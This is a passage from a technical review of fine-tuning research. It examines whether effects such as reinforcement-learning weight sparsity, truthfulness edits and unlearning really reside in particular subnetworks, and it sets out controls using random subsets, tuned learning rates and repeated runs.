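Training software normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, adds the updates to it, and rounds it to 16 bits for the model's computations. This rounding can hide small updates, which is clearest when the same runs are measured in both formats. In *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each step changed more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit ones. In one run, 2.4% of weights changed in a finer 16-bit format and 0.07% in an 8-bit one, as expected from rounding. These figures are for single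 steps, and the share of visible changes grows over a run because the master copy accumulates small updates.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, had already criticised the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 because it treats a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, even though those values are easily distinguishable in the 16-bit format. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its 16-bit value was identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

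The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the rule used. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, kept 53.8% of its weights unchanged by the exact comparison. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for the same model with the fixed tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues' highest figure, 96.0%, falls to 71.8% when they tighten the tolerance to 0.00000001.

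Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They cite work by Shenfeld and others in which training entirely in 32 bits had the same effect without improving performance.

### What is left of the subnetwork

The sparsity is real in the sense that a model running in 16 bits computes with mostly unchanged weights after reinforcement learning, and the tiny updates in the master copy don't affect its behaviour. But the explanation that only a special part of the network receives a learning signal doesn't hold up.

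Rounding also makes the subnetwork experiment much less surprising. If a weight's 16-bit value stays the same throughout a run, freezing it doesn't change the model's computations, so the other weights get the same gradients. Gradient clipping is a small exception because it depends on the combined size of all the gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that 72% of the weights in PRIME never changed and another 8% changed and then came back. Apart from the usual numerical noise, only freezing that 8% could have made much difference. The experiment confirms that the frozen weights weren't needed, but a different result was unlikely. Finding the subnetwork also requires a complete training run, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have chosen those weights in advance.

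The full-rank result has a similar weakness, because rounding can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one. For example, adding 0.0002 to every entry of a 2×2 matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere is a rank-1 update. After rounding, the diagonal entries are unchanged and the other two rise by about 0.00018, so the stored update has rank 2. A near-maximal rank in the stored update therefore doesn't conflict with Thinking Machines' finding that rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

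Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. In one block, the sets of weights changed by training had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Overlap here is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The changes formed stripes along certain rows of the query, key and value matrices and certain columns of the attention output matrix.

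Part of the overlap must come from weight size, since changes show up more easily in small weights in every run. Zhu and colleagues found more changes among the smallest weights than chance would predict. Size alone doesn't obviously produce stripes, though it could if whole rows have small weights.

They attribute the pattern to the pretrained model's geometry and argue that reinforcement learning avoids its "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Changes to these weights were rarer than chance would predict. But principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would hide more of their updates even if reinforcement learning didn't avoid them.

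Their main causal test has the same problem. They rotated the value and output matrices of one layer without changing the model's function, and did the same in another layer while also shuffling its attention heads. After training, the positions of the changed weights in those layers matched those in the original run no better than chance. A rotation moves the small weights to new positions, and shuffling the heads moves everything, so the positions would probably have stopped matching regardless of what determines which weights change.

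In the Qwen models studied, supervised fine-tuning also rotated the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices much more than reinforcement learning did, and rounding explains less of this result. In one comparison, the two methods had reached similar maths performance. But a smaller update also rotates these directions less, and the comparison doesn't adjust for update size.

Training runs can change many of the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of reinforcement-learning models, each pair built from one base model, and found that the two models' updates at each layer were almost perpendicular. Averaging such models also tended to make them worse, while averaging two supervised models made them better. If the runs do share a subnetwork, they change weights in the same places without reaching the same solution.

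### The output head in supervised and reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues also found that, in their 7-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning changed a large part of the output head, while reinforcement learning rarely changed it. This difference matters for any attempt to separate the head from the backbone. The normalisation layers and token embeddings hardly changed under either method.

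They suggest that the head changes to fit the supervised labels. The head's gradient makes this plausible. Supervised training keeps raising the scores of the labelled tokens, including ones the model would seldom have written. In reinforcement learning, the model samples the tokens itself, and over tokens drawn from its own probabilities, the gradients for each row of the head average to zero unless the reward favours some of them. Adam rescales the gradients, so their size matters less than whether their direction is consistent, and gradients that cancel would rarely add up to a visible change. Supervised training's higher learning rates probably contribute too.

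If this pattern is general, decoding a middle layer through each model's own head is safer after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning leaves the two heads nearly the same. Most of the behavioural change from reinforcement learning would then have to come from the backbone. But the evidence comes from a few public models, which vary a lot. In one of Wu and colleagues' supervised models, 60% of all weights were unchanged, compared with only 47% in one of their reinforcement-learning models.

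### Whether importance shows where to train

Finding the important parts of a model would be more useful if it also showed which parts to train. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, an early test of this, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring a fact back. They also edited the weights of single feed-forward layers to replace the fact with a new one. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The two-parameter model helps explain this, since training either a or b is enough to produce the new function, whatever each contributed to the old one.

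A newer approach tries to predict which parts will be important after training. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that a model that can't yet do a task has no mechanism for it to find, so looking for important parts in the pretrained model may be misleading. They first run a very light trial fine-tuning, on 1% of the data and at 1% of the normal learning rate, which produces a small update δ. They then extrapolate each part's importance E:

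E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½ [S(θ₀) + S(θ₀ + Kδ)] · Kδ

S is the gradient of the importance score with respect to the parameters, and K scales the trial update to the length of a full one. They don't know the right K, so they average over ten values of K. They then train only the 20% of weights with the highest predicted importance. The table gives accuracy for Mistral 7B with five ways of choosing the weights.

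| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Important in the pretrained model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Important after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted to be important after training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

On logic, the weights that were important in the pretrained model did slightly worse than random ones, roughly as one would expect from Hase and colleagues' result. The same happened in one of three tests that used importance to set the ranks of low-rank adapters. Most of the improvement on arithmetic came from the trial run, and the extrapolation added 12 points.

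The first row makes the comparison difficult to trust. Full fine-tuning should score higher than 15.7% on arithmetic if training a fifth of the same weights gives almost perfect results. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited full fine-tuning badly. If so, part of the apparent benefit of selecting weights would come from more stable training. The paper's scores on language tasks also differ by exactly ten points between its two main tables.

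Zuo and colleagues return to using the pretrained model to choose layers, with better results. Their studies of trained adapters motivate the method, but it doesn't require one. For each layer of the frozen model, it sets the attention output and then the feed-forward output to zero, and adds up how much the model's prediction changes. They then train adapters only in the layers with the highest totals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters in eight of the 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, while adapters in all the layers averaged 56.9%. At rank 32, the averages were 62.2% and 60.4%.

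So a model can do without most of its adapters if the rest are in reasonable places. It is less certain how much the importance scores helped, because eight good layers are enough to beat adapters in every layer, even if they aren't the best eight. The scores also measure how much the pretrained model depends on each layer, and most models break down if their first layers stop working, whatever the task.

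Zuo and colleagues emphasise how much the important layers vary by task. In their smaller 24-layer model, the seven most important layers for any two datasets overlapped by 39.5% on average, by the same measure that Zhu and colleagues used. This is about four shared layers, compared with about two for random sets of seven. The first three layers were among the top seven for every dataset.

Importance may be a better guide to what to freeze. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task generally made a model worse at an unrelated one, and report that the damage was greater when the two tasks shared more of their important edges. That would explain why freezing the shared components helped. The pair-by-pair results for Llama-2-7B don't fit this account well. Training on one question-answering dataset lowered the model's score on a translation dataset by 88%, although the two shared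 only 3.5% of their important edges. Training on restaurant reviews lowered its score on that question-answering dataset by less than 1%, although those two shared 44.5%. If all 24 published changes for this model are losses, their rank correlation with overlap is about −0.2.

Freezing almost any large part of a model reduces forgetting, but Li and colleagues didn't compare freezing the shared components with freezing a random set of the same size. They also didn't report how well the partly frozen models learned the new task. Aguilar's freezing experiment on Qwen3-1.7B included both checks, but he chose which weights to freeze by their predicted inherited change, not their importance.

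## Controls: random subsets, learning rates and repeated runs

When training a small part of a model reproduces an effect of full fine-tuning, researchers often conclude that the effect resides in that part. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Full fine-tuning produces the effect.
2. Training only the subset S also produces it.
3. If the effect didn't reside in S, training only S would not have produced it.
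4. So the effect resides in S.

The first two premises are experimental results. Papers usually leave the third unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. The third premise implies that other subsets of the same size would fail, but often they don't. For example, Ben-Zaken and colleagues recovered 81% of the gain by fine-tuning a random 0.09% of BERT's weights.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. If q is the probability that a subset with no special role would succeed anyway, the success of S multiplies the odds that the effect resides there by at most 1/q. When one random subset in 20 succeeds, that is a factor of 20. When nine in ten succeed, it is 1.1, which is hardly evidence at all. Training matched random subsets is a way to estimate q. (Even a very low q would show only that S is an unusually good place to learn the effect, not that an ordinary full update put it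 there.)

### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch found a case where this control undermined seemingly excellent evidence for a location. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 7B, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following the existing method of inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method then adds to each chosen head's output a constant vector pointing from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on truthful ones.

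With these edits, the chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. But the probe and the edit both come from the same activations. Where a probe is inaccurate, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, so the edit will work poorly at that head even if a better edit could have worked there.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit. For a truthful answer y⁺ and a false one y⁻, they minimised

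[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer, π is the edited model's, and τ sets how far the truthful answer should pull ahead. The edit itself was a rank-1 adapter on the attention output matrix W of each layer, written so that it adds

(a · o) Wb

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and b is zero except at the heads under test.

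Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an adapter that could use every head. Trained edits at random heads often worked just as well, even though the same random heads had done so badly before. Wang and Veitch then sampled 24 single heads at random. Edits at five of them matched that adapter, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

If that sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work. Most single heads fell short, so location matters to some extent, but a researcher who tried ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. Reporting only that head would make it look as if truthfulness were located there.

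Two details of the design limit the result. The benchmark for "full" tuning was itself a rank-1 adapter on the attention output matrices, so the experiment doesn't compare editing single heads with training every weight. The edits were also only partly local, because b was confined to the chosen heads but a could read from all 32 heads in the layer. In a single-head edit, a held 4,096 of the 4,224 trainable numbers. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on a multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers. They may therefore have some special connection with what the model treats as true, even if they have none with what it writes.

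### Training random weights

A more general form of the control trains individual weights chosen at random instead of whole heads or layers. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, applied a fixed random mask to the query and value matrices of OPT models, an older family of language models from Meta, and trained only the weights the mask selected. The table gives average scores on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each.

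| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |
| 0.001% in whole columns | 55.25 | 65.90 | 71.47 |

The percentages are shares of all the model's parameters, including those the mask could never select. In the largest model, 0.001% is about 130,000 weights, or roughly 0.006% of the query and value weights. Training only these weights came within 0.67 points of full fine-tuning. That gap is too small to interpret, because scores on CB, one of the 11 datasets, ranged from 76.2 to 91.7 across the methods tested on this model, enough to move the average by 1.4 points. Xu and Zhang don't give scores for the models before fine-tuning, so recovery can't be calculated, and some of the similarity in scores may reflect what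 OPT could already do.

Xu and Zhang also found that a random subset can fall behind full fine-tuning when there is more training data. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, tuning a random 0.01% of OPT-1.3B's parameters scored 68.8 with 1,000 training examples, against 67.6 for full fine-tuning. With all 27,300 examples, the random subset scored 74.5 and full fine-tuning scored 81.2. Xu and Zhang attribute this to capacity, because larger datasets take more parameters to fit. A finding that any subset is enough, or that a particular one is, may therefore hold only for small datasets.

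In the last row of the table, trainable weights confined to whole columns of a matrix did worse than the same number scattered at random. So if the candidate is a set of columns, heads or layers, the control should be a random set of the same kind. A scattered control would be harder to beat for reasons unrelated to where the effect is.

Random masks have since done well in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same result as Mukherjee and colleagues, that training only the weights that reinforcement learning had changed gives virtually the same model as training them all. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trains randomly chosen weights instead. For each task it draws 20 independent masks, each covering 1% of a small Qwen model, and nearly all of them match or beat full training. Any two masks overlap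 on about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. The paper counts all 20 as successes, which gives 95% confidence that at least 86% of such masks would work.

That result shows that performance on these tasks doesn't depend on training one particular subnetwork. It doesn't contradict the other half of the earlier finding, that training only the changed weights leads to nearly the same parameter values as full training. Training a random 1% can't reach those values, because the other 99% of the weights stay where they were.

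### When the choice of location does matter

The best defences of localisation come from research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget something. That research also began with evidence against localisation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly stored the knowledge.

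One reply is that those experiments measured too little. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge about particular people from models that handle images and text by updating the few feed-forward layers that causal tracing ranked highest. Updating random or bottom-ranked layers could also cause forgetting, but only by wrecking what the model was supposed to retain, and updating middle-ranked layers caused too little forgetting. Only the top-ranked layers gave good results for both forgetting and retention. The same study shows that causal tracing can mislead, though, because it also found a strong peak in the attention layers, and updating those removed almost nothing.

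In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used circuit discovery to pick 800 components of Mistral 7B, such as the query matrix of a single head, and fine-tuned only those. This beat full fine-tuning at learning a task while preserving an older ability, but had no substantial advantage over fine-tuning 800 random components with the same balance of attention and feed-forward parts. They attribute the lack of advantage to the circuit changing during training, which leaves the one found in the pretrained model out of date. Choosing components from the circuit found after full fine-tuning did give a clear advantage, and so did choosing a larger circuit from the start.

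They add that feed-forward circuits move less than attention circuits, and that localisation therefore works better for factual knowledge. The results support this only slightly. For unlearning hazardous biology, the chosen components beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For unlearning a pattern-copying skill that depends mainly on attention, the margins were 0.3 and 0.8 points.

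The most convincing defence is an experiment in which the researchers chose which weights would store the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two OLMo models on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and masked the gradients so that training on a group's details changed only that group's weights. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept.

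Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether existing unlearning methods changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a weight from the true location scores higher for change than one from elsewhere, which is 0.5 by chance. In the test on email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of the existing methods, scored 0.515, while an oracle method that was told the true location scored 0.915. Judged by outputs, SimNPO had forgotten nearly as well as the oracle. But when they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times, the oracle's model leaked the fewest. Output scores alone did not reveal this difference, and the same could be true of the experiments in which random regions did as well as chosen ones.

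However, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences. A more serious problem is that the main comparison has no arm that gives the oracle's objective a wrong mask of the same size, so some of the oracle's advantage may come from editing only 15% of the eligible weights, whichever weights those are. The experiment shows that location can matter once training has confined knowledge to particular weights. But the masks were chosen at random, so it also shows that a random 5% of the weights was a suitable place to store that knowledge.

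### How many random subsets, and which

A single random subset is a poor control because results can vary widely between draws. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied attention heads that let an audio model keep track of six speakers. He pushed the attention of selected heads towards one speaker and counted how often the model then described that speaker. In Ultravox, one set of 29 selected heads succeeded on 38.3% of trials, while five random sets with the same number of heads in every layer ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. Compared with only one of those random sets, the selected heads could have looked anywhere from 37 points better to 27 points worse. In another model, five similar draws all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%, so the spread has to be measured each time.

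As Das points out, error bars computed by resampling the test questions don't help. They measure how much the score would vary with other questions, but the larger uncertainty comes from which heads were randomly selected.

Ranking the candidate among many random subsets avoids this. If k of R random subsets do at least as well as the candidate, then

p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

A comparison with 20 random subsets can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) starts with 20 random subsets for each set of heads, then repeats two of the tests with 250, which lowers the limit to about 0.004.

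Random subsets should at least match the candidate in number of parameters and type of component. Matching the layers as well tests whether the chosen heads matter more than their neighbours, but it makes no sense when the claim is about layers. Dahiya and Blondin used even closer matching to test the name-copying heads they had transplanted into an early checkpoint of Pythia 160M. For each head, they looked in the same layer for others that resembled it on six measured features, including how much it attends to names, and built 200 control sets from these. The selected heads ranked first, so they are unusual even among similar heads, but their effect was only slightly larger than that of the best control set (0.319 against 0.316). On a harder version with three names, at least one control set had a larger effect than the selected heads (0.250 against 0.240).

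### Learning rates

Smaller subsets usually need higher learning rates. For OPT-13B on film reviews, Xu and Zhang found that the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 with 1% of the weights trainable. Each further tenfold cut in the number of trainable weights raised the best rate tenfold, up to 0.1 with 0.001% trainable, a rate at which full fine-tuning would diverge.

A toy example shows why. Suppose that an output is the sum of 1,000 weights and has to rise by 1. If all the weights can change, each has to move by 0.001. If only ten can, each has to move by 0.1. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the same rate the smaller set needs 100 times as many steps. The higher rate is safe because the loss curves less steeply when fewer weights move together. For linear regression with n examples, gradient descent is stable when

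η < 2n / λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX restricted to the trainable weights. Xu and Zhang prove that this eigenvalue shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of weights that can train.

With a learning rate of 0.000001 for both full fine-tuning and a random 0.001% of OPT-13B's weights, the subset would have barely changed in the five epochs allowed, and a researcher might have concluded that so few weights can't learn the task. Xu and Zhang tested this directly and found that, at low learning rates, models trained with sparse masks kept improving for as long as training continued. A shared rate can also favour the small subset if it is too high for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found the same problem with low-rank adapters.

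Each arm therefore needs its own learning-rate search over a wide enough range. Xu and Zhang tried nothing above 0.1, which was the best rate for the sparsest mask of OPT-13B on nine of the 11 datasets, so a higher rate might have been better still. Wang and Veitch also raised the rate as the number of heads fell, from 0.0001 for all heads to 0.0005 for 16 and 0.002 for one. Without that adjustment, they might well have concluded that single heads don't work.

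### Equal loss and equal update size

Even well-tuned arms can finish at different losses, which can distort any comparison of their hidden representations. In the two-parameter model, the hidden value ends at 1.414 after full fine-tuning and at 2 after training a alone. If someone stops the second run early, when a has reached 1.414, the hidden values are identical and restricted training seems to have reproduced the representational change exactly, but the restricted model's output is still 1.414 instead of 2. The difference in hidden values appears only when the two runs are compared at equal loss.

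Saving checkpoints throughout each run lets researchers compare arms at the same training loss. Plotting representational change against loss for the whole run is better than picking one point, because it also shows when an arm's curve ends at a higher loss than the others reach.

Two arms with equal loss will often have updates of very different sizes. In the example with 1,000 weights, training them all moves the parameters a Euclidean distance of 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03, while training ten moves them 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. Xu and Zhang found the same pattern in real models, where those trained with sparser masks ended further from the pretrained weights. Forcing the sizes to match would leave one arm undertrained, so for most questions about fine-tuning it is sensible to match the loss and report the update size. Matching the size makes sense when the question is how much damage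 an update of a given size does.

### Repeated runs

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a single run can fail to show. The PayPal team fine-tuned small models with low-rank adapters to choose among lettered options. In one arm they also trained the 26 rows of the output head for the letters, and in the other they froze those rows. On a hard test of 111 questions, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% with trained rows and 67.6% with frozen ones, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% and 54.1%, respectively.

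This result doesn't establish that training the head hurts, because two nearly identical runs differed by more than the two arms did. The team had also released a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the same data, schedule and seed as the frozen arm. The main differences were the numerical precision of one calculation and the version of the training file. The released model scored 61.3%. On a larger set of 7,371 questions, the two runs differed by only 1.1 points, yet a standard test gave p = 0.0046 because it accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs.

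Across five comparable 2-billion-parameter runs, scores on the hard test ranged from 61.3% to 73.0%. The seed doesn't explain all of this spread, since the best run also used different data, code and batch shapes. But the spread is more than twice the score difference between trained and frozen rows, and Weng and colleagues treat differences below about ten points on this test as unresolved. With one run per arm, they conclude only that training the rows brought no benefit they could measure.

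### A worked design

Suppose that someone fine-tunes a 32-layer model to refuse harmful requests and claims that the effect lies in the last four layers. The token embedding, output head and final normalisation should stay frozen in every arm, including full fine-tuning, so that they can't carry the effect. (A separate comparison can test what they add.) The arms are then:

| Arm | Layers trained | Matched control |
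|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 32 | Repeated runs |
| Last four alone | 29 to 32 | Each other block of four, trained alone |
| Last four frozen | 1 to 28 | Each other block of four, frozen |
| Last four grafted | None | Each other block of four, grafted |
| Last four reverted | None | Each other block of four, reverted |

Since the candidate is a run of neighbouring layers, the controls should be too. Only 25 blocks of four consecutive layers don't overlap with the last four, so we can test them all instead of drawing at random. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/26, or 0.038, which is approximate because the blocks overlap. Random sets of four separate layers would give more draws. The claim also has to come before the test, because if someone picked the last four for scoring best on the same data, their high rank wouldn't support the claim.

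Every arm gets the same five widely spaced learning rates, and each arm's best rate is chosen on validation data. If any arm's best rate is at the edge of the range, the range needs extending for all the arms. Full fine-tuning and the two training arms for the last four also need about five runs each with different seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs per arm are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, while detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 35 runs per arm. The other blocks have only one run each at their chosen rate, so it is fairer to rank the last four among them using a single run than the average of five, because averages vary less.

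This comes to 277 training runs, 27 for the main arms and 250 for the controls, which is feasible with a small model but expensive with a large one. Grafts and reversions need no training, so they are the place to start on a tight budget.

Refusal rates measure behaviour. To measure changes in the representations, one can run a fixed set of texts through every model and record how each hidden state differs from the pretrained one, dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the pretrained model. The cosine between a restricted model's change and a fully fine-tuned model's change shows whether they moved in the same direction, and the ratio of lengths shows whether they moved equally far. Two full runs with different seeds won't agree perfectly, and a restricted run can't be expected to match a full run more closely than they match each other. All these comparisons should be made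 at equal training loss. When only the last four layers train, the output of layer 28 can't change. If full fine-tuning changes that output a lot, restricted training hasn't reproduced the full representational change, even if the refusal rates match.

| Results | What they would show |
|---|---|
| The last four work alone, and so do most other blocks | Many parts of the model can learn to refuse, so this is no evidence for the last four in particular |
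| Only the last four work alone, but training also succeeds with them frozen | They are an unusually good place to learn refusal, though the other 28 layers together can replace them |
| Only the last four work alone, freezing them prevents learning, and grafting them does little | Training needs them, but in the full model they depend on changes in earlier layers |
| As above, but grafting them recovers nearly everything and reverting them removes it | The claim holds for this model, task and training method |
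| Refusals match, but hidden states differ more than they do between full runs | The last four reach the same behaviour by a different route |
| The last four fail at every rate, even with longer training, while other blocks succeed | They can't learn refusal alone, though the full update may still rely on them |

The freezing, grafting and reverting results need controls as well. If freezing any four layers prevents learning, or reverting any four removes the refusals, the last four aren't special in that respect either. Even the fourth pattern doesn't show whether one of the four layers would have been enough. Testing that would take a second round with single layers.
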